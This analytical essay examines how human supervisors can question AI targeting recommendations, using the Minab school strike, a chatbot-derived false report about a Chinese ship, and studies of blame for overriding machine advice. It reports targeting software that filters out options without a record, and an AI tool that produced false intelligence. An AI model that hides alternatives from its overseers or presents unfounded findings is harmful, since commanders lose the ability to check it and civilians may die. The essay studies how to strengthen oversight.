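Even with plenty of time, a supervisor can challenge only the options the software shows. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, argues in *The Triage Trap* (War on the Rocks) that AI systems can remove options before a commander sees them. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander can see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the software presents only one target, and the commander can approve or reject it but doesn't know what the alternatives were.

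Talbert's clearest example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left through a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera below others with more confident matches. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised an uneven walk. The analyst found the error because a source outside the ranking gave a reason to look and there was time to do so. Talbert offers this single anecdote as an illustration, not as proof.

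Human staff also discard options before briefing a commander, but the commander can ask them what they rejected and why. Software may keep no usable record of what it rejected or why. The commander may also be unable to tell where a recommendation came from. Former officials told Dwoskin that reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a target has no reason to ask about the software's known faults.

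Talbert doesn't think better screens alone will solve this, because doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria decide whether people treat judgement as a duty or as something that slows the unit down and should be minimised. If an evaluation records only how quickly a cell clears its queue, an analyst who asks what the software left out gets no credit for it. The Gospel officer's remark about being judged on output is consistent with this, but Talbert presents an argument about institutions and doesn't measure how evaluations change behaviour.

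He wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, but all of these take time to read. If the cell in the earlier example had to consider two alternatives alongside every recommendation, it would have 4.8 minutes for each option instead of 14.4. A force could limit this requirement to planned strikes on buildings. It could also have reviewers inspect a random sample of what the software filtered out, to see whether it regularly hides useful options. This would not add to every review.

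Some of Talbert's other proposals need much less time. He would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, because a high number can sway someone who hasn't yet looked at the evidence. He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it, since people will tend to approve if that takes one click and a challenge takes five. And whoever authorises a strike would have to explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 such sentences would take about 3.5% of the cell's time. Requiring them would help a supervisor's standing, because the person who wants to strike would have to give a reason, not just the person who objects. But Talbert admits that people under pressure may come to write the sentence by rote, and that some of these measures won't work in missile defence.

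### When there are too many targets

In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan says that reviewers need enough time and authority to evaluate recommendations critically. To ensure this, a unit has to decide in advance whether it will bring in more reviewers, postpone some targets or shorten the checks when the queue grows too long. If nobody decides, the checks will probably get shorter, because reviewers can shorten them without asking anyone. A written minimum review time for each kind of target would require the commander to approve any shorter check and would leave a record of who approved it.

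Removing AI wouldn't necessarily give reviewers more time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody could sort the volume of data Israel collects by hand, and that software helps prevent errors by tired analysts. Software can also take over some routine checks. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven after the strike on the school in Minab so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. If that works, reviewers will have fewer old photographs to query, but they will still need time for the faults the new check misses.

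The unit could count the time a reviewer spends on a query as completed review work, so that someone who makes a reasonable query doesn't end the shift with a lower score than a colleague who approved everything. Giving extra credit for each query would go too far, because reviewers could then raise their scores by querying targets they didn't doubt.

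## Getting an objection to someone who can act on it

A reviewer who has time to question a target still needs to reach somebody who can hold the strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. An analyst had noted years earlier that the building had become a school, but the note never reached senior commanders. Before the attack, those commanders also had warnings that the intelligence on many targets was out of date, and they set them aside. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg and other news organisations, and the accounts don't agree on every step.

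### The strike on 28 February

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* pieces together the morning of the strike from satellite images, video and interviews. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and belonged to a network of more than 30 schools serving families with ties to the Guard. Some pupils were officers' children and others came from the town. When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to collect their children early. Some children were still waiting when munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound and the school collapsed.

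The death toll differs by source. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, but the Associated Press gives 168 as state media's figure for all the dead. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks harm to civilians, counts at least 157 dead and at most 168. According to the Associated Press, it has identified 123 of the 157 as children. Even if the 11 further deaths in its maximum were all children, that would make 134 children, so 168 is more likely to be the total number of dead.

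The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible. President Trump later said he didn't think it was, then said in July that a mistake based on old intelligence was possible.

### The analyst's note from 2019

Satellite images from 2016 already show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, mentions a playground and sports markings that had been visible for years. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

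The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that at least one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS.

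A link between the two systems might not have been enough. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reportedly found that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence, so someone had to re-examine it as well as obtain newer imagery.

A US official told the Associated Press that too few people across military and intelligence staffs learned of the analyst's discovery, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. Senator Kaine (2026) makes a stronger claim in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, writing that the analyst "raised concerns" about the military's assessment of the site. That wording suggests that the analyst told someone, but the press accounts describe only a note in a file, and none of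 them mentions a superior who read it and dismissed it.

The note was also not a challenge in the sense used here, because nobody had proposed a strike on the building in 2019 and the analyst was correcting a fact about a site rather than doubting a recommendation. That may be why the note went no further. Correcting one of many thousands of database entries is less urgent than resolving a doubt about a target on tonight's list, and nobody had acted on the note when the war began.

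Responsibility for the data was also divided. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both databases, while Central Command keeps the list of targets. When Bloomberg asked the agency about the flaws, a spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, from which the Maven system grew, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His view would make the headquarters that strikes responsible for verification, which makes sense because it is the last to handle the target and the only one that knows when the strike will happen.

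### The warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strike lists despite warnings that the intelligence was years old. Common Dreams quotes CNN's three sources as saying that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists. The two also said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. One source said the military "knew within days how the mistake happened".

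Summaries of the CNN report differ on where the warnings came from. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) describes automatic messages in the target database, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts built into the software. Anadolu's Turkish version, *CNN* (2026), says intelligence and military officials messaged one another about needing to review old targets. A later CNN article refers to warnings "in critical databases", which supports the accounts of software alerts, though officials may also have passed the warnings on.

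If the warnings were automatic, Minab is close to the opposite of the situation Rondeaux describes, because the software's warnings were justified and people with full authority overrode them. If officials wrote some of the messages themselves, subordinates objected to using old intelligence and their seniors went ahead anyway. A machine does not overrule a person in either version. These accounts also don't identify anyone who objected beforehand to striking this particular building, or anyone punished for doing so. That is weak evidence that nobody was punished, since nearly all the officials who spoke to ProPublica about the Pentagon's civilian-harm work asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation.

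The commanders were under pressure too. Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it started, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of the CNN report for China's state news agency. Analysts had thousands of records to update. They began with missile launchers, aircraft and other things that could move or threaten American forces, and left fixed sites until later, so the entry for the base beside the school was more than ten years old when the war began.

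It made sense to update the records in that order, but this gave commanders no reason to strike the fixed sites on the first day. Unlike a launcher, which may be gone in an hour, a building will still be there next week. If a site was not important enough to check before the war, the strike on it could probably have waited until someone had checked.

A warning attached to so many records is also of little use to a commander. An officer who sees the same alert on hundreds of targets learns only that the database is old, which everyone in the headquarters probably knew. The 2019 note, in which an analyst had identified this building as a school, stayed in another system. Commanders would have found it much harder to bypass an alert containing that information, though this is an untested inference about how people behave.

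### Other checks before the strike

Several other people should have had a chance to catch the error. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say the compound would have been on a list that military lawyers scrutinise, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing the normal process, not what happened to this target. Even if both checks took place, reviewers who relied on the same database entry would have had the same wrong information.

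American doctrine also has an optional process called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

A no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and other protected sites, could have stopped the strike without anyone having to object. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that the cuts to the civilian-harm programme ended his office's work on updating these lists. But he also said the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there, so the cuts can't explain the whole problem.

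People close to the operation did not agree on why the building was a target. In a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one said the military had listed it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not tell whether the missile had gone to the wrong place or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. A third recalled "some confusion" at first about why the building was on the list. A reviewer needs to know why a building is a target to check whether the reason still holds.

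AI's part in the strike remains uncertain. Semafor's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that this was a known, fixed one. According to Chennamkulath, Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with old intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. Both accounts can be true, because the error was in the database before the war and any software that used it could repeat the error very quickly. Neither account shows that Maven recommended this building.

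### An investigation that stayed inside the command

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) said it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings to the command in April. The Pentagon had not released them by 24 September. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had happened.

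In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for the findings. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also said that Congress had not received enough information. A US official told CNN that the findings were delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. This explanation is plausible given the history of the database.

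The military also skipped a step that normally follows a notable strike. Analysts assess the damage in three stages. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually examines all the available intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this third stage by early July. The US official said the formal investigation replaced it and the two could not happen at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have, and thought leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the agency's unwelcome assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

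Secrecy about the interviews and about strike planning affects supervisors who are still working. Sources told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" what service members said in the interviews, and that only a handful of officers could read it, although it might have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid the same mistake. They also said that the Pentagon and the command were using classification powers to restrict planning details that the services normally share. An analyst elsewhere who knows that a building is a school can't object to a strike on it if they don't know it is a target.

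### The report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, someone found the error in time. In spring 2026 an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that it circulated across the US military and caused immediate alarm. Four people told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

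The report was false. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned boarding, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The article does not identify the officials or explain how they found the error. They may have been doing a routine check, or one of them may have known something about the ship. The incident therefore shows that the military could still call off an operation at a late stage, but not that it had a reliable way to get a doubt to the right person.

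The ship probably also received far more attention than the school. Boarding a Chinese vessel could start a confrontation with China, so every headquarters that read the report had reason to ask whether it was true. The building in Minab was one entry on a very long list. No force can scrutinize every target as closely as an operation that risks war with a major power, so it needs a procedure for ordinary targets that works when nobody senior is paying special attention.

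The false report also went out before its correction. Once a document has gone to many headquarters, the correction has to reach each of them, and anyone who misses it will go on planning from the original. Readers would also have needed to know that a chatbot had contributed, because otherwise the report would have looked like any other analyst's work.

### What a working route needs

What went wrong at Minab and with the ship suggests that a reporting route needs four things: a shared record, a named recipient, a deadline, and a block that only a recorded decision can lift. A force that adopts these requirements would still have to test them.

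Everyone who develops, reviews or approves a target should see the same record of it. The record should give the reason for the target, the date of the latest image, any software that contributed and every doubt raised. A shared record spreads any mistake to everyone who uses it, so reviewers should be able to add doubts but not delete them. Secrecy is the main obstacle, since many analysts are not allowed to see the strike list. They could instead attach a doubt to a location. The analyst in 2019 would then have marked the building as a school without knowing whether anyone planned to attack it, and the mark would have appeared as soon as someone began planning an attack.

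A doubt in a shared record can still go unread, as the repeated reviews of the Minab building suggest. It should go to a specific post that is staffed on every shift, with a deputy for when that person is busy or asleep. Whoever fills the post needs the power to pause the strike and should not be the officer under pressure to produce targets. At Minab, only a senior officer could approve a target for the strike list, but the senior officers were the ones in a hurry. If the recipient doesn't answer, the supervisor should be able to go to a second person outside the unit. The Patriot officer who reported false tracks every day in 2003 could reach higher command but had no evident way to make anyone there reply.

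The deadline for answering a doubt about a target should depend on how soon the target might be struck. If nobody plans to strike it, the limit could be 30 days, for example. Once the target is on a strike list, the answer has to come before the weapon is launched. If no answer comes, a planned strike on a fixed building should wait, while an air-defence crew may have to go ahead. Whoever raised the doubt should also receive the answer, partly because they may notice that it is wrong.

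Commanders at Minab could apparently set the warnings aside and carry on. A block would keep the target off the strike list until a named officer recorded a decision to lift the block. The protection this gives depends on what the officer has to do before lifting it. The earlier cell, for example, has 14,400 minutes a day to review 1,000 recommendations, and 200 of them might rest on records older than the unit allows.

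| Condition for lifting each block | Total minutes | Share of the cell's day |
|---|---|---|
| A full 40-minute check | 8,000 | 56% |
| A five-minute look at a recent image | 1,000 | 7% |
| One sentence explaining why the strike should go ahead | 100 | 0.7% |

A full check of every old record would take more than half the day, and a commander at the start of a war would almost certainly refuse it. If a single sentence were enough to lift a block, one officer could lift all 200 in under two hours without looking at any pictures, and the record would only help identify who made the mistake afterward. The five-minute look best balances speed and scrutiny. It might well have been enough at Minab, where a recent image showed children in the yard, although earlier reviewers had looked at the site and left the entry unchanged.

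A unit could therefore require a recent image of any fixed site and forbid officers to lift blocks in bulk. If there is no image, the officer would have to explain why the strike can't wait for one. Any officer who lifts a block should have to address the specific doubt behind it. Urgency may justify striking a launcher on old intelligence, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a note that the building is a school.

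Better software can help reviewers find specific reasons to doubt a target. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which could alert a reviewer when a supposed barracks appears on the map as a school. Palantir's new check in Maven may also catch some old records. But commanders at Minab already had warnings and bypassed them. A new alert will do little if commanders can dismiss it just as easily, and they will soon do so by habit if it is often wrong.

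A supervisor can also object to part of an operation without trying to cancel all of it. The block where the school stood contained buildings used by the Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. A commander who had received the analyst's note could have removed one building from the list and attacked the others at night, when the school was empty. A supervisor who can propose a change like that is asking for much less than one who has to stop the strike, and is more likely to get it.

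## How supervisors who object are judged, and who is blamed

A supervisor who reaches the right officer and asks for only a small change still has to be believed. Commanders decide whom to listen to partly by remembering how earlier objections turned out, and a good supervisor's record can look poor.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer challenges 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, which makes 125 challenges, 30 of them correct. Developers then improve the system so that only 10 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong. With the same rates, the reviewer now makes 105 challenges, 6 of them correct.

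| | 5% of recommendations wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges to wrong recommendations | 30 | 6 |
| Challenges to right recommendations | 95 | 99 |
| Share of challenges that are correct | 24% | 5.7% |
| Chance that a newcomer's first ten challenges are all incorrect | 6% | 56% |
| Success rate compared with objecting at random | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |

This count goes by outcome, as a busy commander's probably would, and not by whether each challenge was sound.

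The reviewer looks much worse with the better system. A newcomer's first ten objections are more likely than not to all be wrong, and by then colleagues may have stopped listening. To get back to 24%, the reviewer would have to doubt fewer than 2% of the right recommendations while still catching as many errors. That may be impossible if the system's remaining errors are the hardest to see.

The commander has some reason to be less patient. If each challenge takes 40 minutes to check, as in the earlier example of a targeting cell, the unit spends just under three hours for every error it catches with the old system and nearly 12 with the new one. Twelve hours is still worth spending to avoid bombing a school, but it may be too much for a minor change of route. This doesn't mean the reviewer has become worse at the job. Someone who objected at random would be right 5% of the time with the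 old system and 1% with the new one, so the reviewer now beats chance by a slightly larger factor. A fair performance report would compare the reviewer's success rate with the system's error rate.

In practice the record will look worse than this, because a unit rarely confirms that it was right to withhold a strike. If nobody bombs the building, nobody assesses the damage, and the file may never show whether it was a barracks or a school. A needless halt can be much more obvious, since a spared launcher may fire the next morning. If the unit confirms only one in three correct challenges and treats the rest as false alarms, the reviewer's 24% falls to 8%, and the 5.7% falls to about 2%. Rechecking some withheld targets later would correct part of this, but it would take analysts away from new ones.

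### Who answers for a wrong decision

A wrong override is easy to blame on one person. The log shows that the software recommended a strike, a named supervisor stopped it, and the targeted launcher then fired. A supervisor who approves a wrong strike can point to the software, the people who supplied its data, and the commander who signed the order. Approving would therefore seem safer for a supervisor who cares about their career.

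*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the public and investigators tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

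Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

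The operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic system and were wrong. Elish also discusses a safety driver who failed to override one. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and the car's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, press coverage had turned to the safety driver, who was seen on video looking down just before the crash. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

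The nearest human can be blamed for stepping in or for failing to, and how often supervisors challenge the AI depends on which they fear more. A supervisor who expects to be blamed for every bad strike has a reason to object often and in writing. Some of those objections will be made for self-protection, which further lowers the success rate of objections. If supervisors instead expect blame for every needless halt, they have a reason to approve the AI's recommendations.

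In day-to-day work, supervisors probably fear halting needlessly more than allowing a wrong strike, because the commander sees a needless halt immediately, whereas a wrong strike may take months to confirm. After a notorious disaster, the reverse may be true for a while. Elish studied accidents and how people described them, not how operators behaved afterwards, so her work can't show which fear is stronger.

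The nearest human does not always take the blame. The Patriot crews of 2003 were not disciplined. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. Military secrecy could also give investigators time before an accident becomes public, but it could leave the public with only the armed force's own account.

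Workplaces that use software to support decisions can create the same mismatch without an accident. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) describe employees who lose influence over decisions but remain just as responsible for them. They argue that people should not be responsible for more than they have the power to decide. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they built an online tool whose users answer two questions: who has to bear the consequences when a system goes wrong, and who may halt it. The tool flags anyone named in the first answer but not the second. The pandemic prevented the planned case studies, so the tool's usefulness is unproven, but an armed force could ask the same two questions about a targeting cell in an afternoon.

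Removing blame altogether would be a mistake. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and relied less on the machine. A supervisor should have to answer for a careless approval or a careless halt. But it is unfair to make someone answer for a strike they had no power to stop, or to treat a careless halt as worse than an equally careless approval.

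### Experiments on rejecting machine advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether people judge a doctor more harshly for wrongly rejecting an AI system's advice than for wrongly accepting it. They asked US adults to imagine they were jurors. In the scenario, a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consulted an AI system that recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a much higher one. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

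Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples, including German physicians. The physicians' judgements matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, and an officer who oversteps is also likely to be judged by other officers.

The table groups the results by the dose the doctor gave, so each pair of columns compares the same treatment with and without the AI's support.

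| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

The published mean for physicians judging an unusual dose with the AI's agreement contains a misprint, so the figure here is estimated from the reported differences between groups.

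Among US adults in 2020, doctors who went against the AI were rated 1.22 points lower, whichever dose they chose. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points. The drop shows that the size of the penalty isn't fixed, but it may not mean that the public had become more sceptical of AI, because the two surveys recruited people differently. The German results are less consistent. The adults penalised doctors who gave the standard dose for disagreeing with the AI, but hardly penalised those who gave the unusual dose. Among the physicians, the difference was statistically significant only for the unusual dose.

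In all four samples, the doctor who departed from both the AI and standard practice got the lowest rating. A doctor who rejected the AI to follow standard practice was rated higher. If officers judge each other in a similar way, a supervisor who says "the procedure requires an image from this month" will be judged much more favorably than one who says "I don't trust this one", even if both objections lead to the same halt.

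A second set of experiments compared disagreeing with a machine to having no machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, just over 56% of participants sided against the radiologist. The figure was 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it.

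The radiologist therefore fared about six percentage points better when the AI made the same error, and almost 19 points worse when the AI was right and the radiologist disagreed. This is good evidence of uneven blame, though it also has an innocent explanation. An AI's warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, so someone who ignores one may deserve more blame than someone who never had one. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share who sided against the radiologist from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume that AI gets everything right.

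In a follow-up study, the researchers tested whether the way a radiologist worked made a difference. The AI flagged the scan, and the radiologist still concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that three-quarters of the mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Penn State, one of the universities involved, notes that the study did not explore why. Still, a supervisor who overrules a system after a visible second look would probably get more sympathy than one who does so after only one, and a unit could make the second look part of its procedure.

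This evidence does not show that people readily share blame with a machine. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and lower scores left more with the decision-maker. When the decision-maker followed advice to act generously, the score was 37.5 for a human adviser and 35 for an AI. This tiny difference suggests that people assign slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. Participants also punished decision-makers no less for following a human's advice than for following an AI's. However, Adensamer and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people could shift blame more easily after delegating a task to a machine.

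So an officer who approves a wrong target can't count on the software as an excuse. The medical results suggest only that this officer would be in less trouble than one who wrongly rejected a good target. In every medical scenario, the doctor made the wrong choice and someone was harmed. The experiments therefore didn't test how people judge a supervisor who rejects bad advice and prevents a disaster, which is the case that matters most for whether people speak up again.

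### Military monitors who dissented

None of the accounts of Patriot, Lavender, the Minab strike or the false report about the Chinese ship identifies a service member punished by their military for disputing an AI output. It may still have happened, because performance reports are confidential and a poor one need not mention the dispute behind it. Older cases show what happened to people who questioned other kinds of military judgement, though most of these cases are only loosely similar to challenging an AI.

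| Case | What the person questioned or contradicted | Resemblance to challenging an AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | A computer's warning of a missile attack | Close, though the system was not AI in the current sense |
| Video screeners, Uruzgan, 2010 | A drone crew's description of a convoy | Partial: they checked a target, but people had identified it |
| Baghuz, 2019 | The handling of a strike that had already happened | Slight |
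| Israeli border observers, 2023 | Commanders' belief that Hamas would not attack | Slight |
| Defense Intelligence Agency director, 2025 | Political leaders' account of a strike's success | Slight |

Keating observes that many people who call for a human in the loop seem to have Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles and gave the warning its highest level of reliability. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that one could do so in those conditions. Radar operators had also seen no missiles, but protocol required the decision to rest on the computer. He phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he put his chances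 of being right at 50-50.

Petrov understood that he risked more blame for dismissing the warning than for reporting it. If he had reported the warning to his superiors, he told the BBC, "nobody would have said a word against it." He thought his colleagues, who were all career soldiers, would have reported it.

Whether Petrov was punished for his decision is less clear than the legend suggests. The BBC reports that he received an official reprimand a few days later for mistakes in the logbook, not for the decision. A 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal describes him holding an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other during the crisis, which would explain the gaps in the log. He was not promoted again, but he denied that his superiors had persecuted him and said that he kept working command shifts. He left the military the next year for a technical job working on satellites.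 According to armscontrol.ru, however, he believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment that the Soviet Union had rushed into service.

These accounts fit together if the investigators wanted somebody to blame, could fault only the logbook, and took it no further. The case is reasonable evidence that an armed force can reprimand a dissenter without criticising the dissent, but it doesn't prove the investigators' motive. Petrov also had advantages that most supervisors lack. He was a lieutenant colonel, he had written the emergency protocol, and he had a direct line to headquarters.

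In February 2010 a Predator drone followed a convoy of vehicles near a small American force in Uruzgan, in central Afghanistan. The drone's crew were on an Air Force base in the United States, and analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the same video. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes the Florida team, in which a coordinator supervised two screeners. The chief screener was a civilian contractor, and the other was a junior Air Force officer.

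According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), a drone crew led the ground commander to believe that a convoy in Afghanistan held only armed insurgents, although someone had spotted two children near the vehicles. In a transcript of the drone crew's conversation, one member complains that the screeners are quick to call out children but not rifles. American helicopters then attacked the convoy, and stopped firing when their crews saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. The military first counted 23 dead civilians, and later reports gave at least 15.

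Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Press Herald. Article 36 (2022), a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law, goes further, arguing that the people involved had already decided they wanted the strike and then worked to make it fit the rules, partly by dismissing signs of women and children. On that reading, a screener who reported a child was challenging the crew's reason for wanting to fire, and a clearer picture of the child might not have helped.

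The Army captain who ordered the strike did rely partly on the chief screener's analysis, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reports. McHale was surprised to learn that she was a civilian and asked her, "What company do you work for?" In Florida, the officer in charge of the mission had become worried enough to bring in more staff, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction from the investigation's files, but the strike went ahead. The screeners' observations had to reach the ground commander through a drone crew who wanted to fire and who could soften a doubt without openly rejecting it.

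The Army punished people for the failure, not for the doubts. Four officers received career-damaging reprimands, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. So a wrong approval can also damage a career, at least when civilians die and the victims' government complains. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes another strike that went ahead although someone had noticed a warning sign. An analyst in Indiana saw that the supposed enemy was shooting away from a group of Marines, but the drone still fired and killed Americans.

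In March 2019 US aircraft struck a large crowd at Baghuz, in Syria, and probably killed about 70 people, including dozens of civilians. The dissent came after the strike. An analyst in Qatar who was watching drone video typed "Who dropped that?" into a chat system, according to GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*. He or she evidently had no chance to object beforehand. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, tried to have the strike investigated as a possible war crime and eventually wrote to Senate staff, saying he was risking retaliation. Gene Tate, who worked on the case in the Pentagon inspector general's office, said he lost his job after criticising the lack of action. This is the clearest claim of reprisal in any of these cases, but it is Tate's own account and concerns an inquiry into a past strike.

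Israel's border observers, mostly young women doing their military service, watched camera feeds from the fence around Gaza. Observers who survived the Hamas attack of October 2023 have told journalists that they had reported unusual activity for months and that their superiors dismissed it. Like the Unit 8200 analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans, they contradicted their commanders' expectations rather than the output of software.

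Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, was at the other end of the hierarchy. In 2025 his agency's assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Cohen reports that the agency made the assessment as part of its normal role, without a specific request, and that the White House and Hegseth were angry with its leaders after the press published the findings. Kruse was later dismissed. Cohen's sources link his dismissal to the assessment, but the article gives no official reason for it, so the link is plausible but unproven.

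### How one penalty silences others

One of Cohen's sources suspected that Pentagon leaders skipped the usual review of the Minab strike to avoid another such finding. If so, a single unwelcome assessment made the organisation less willing to investigate.

Research in civilian workplaces explains how this can happen without anyone giving an order. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% could recall at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear of being labelled or seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker. That is close to the penalty Rondeaux describes, which can deter people from objecting even if nobody loses a promotion.

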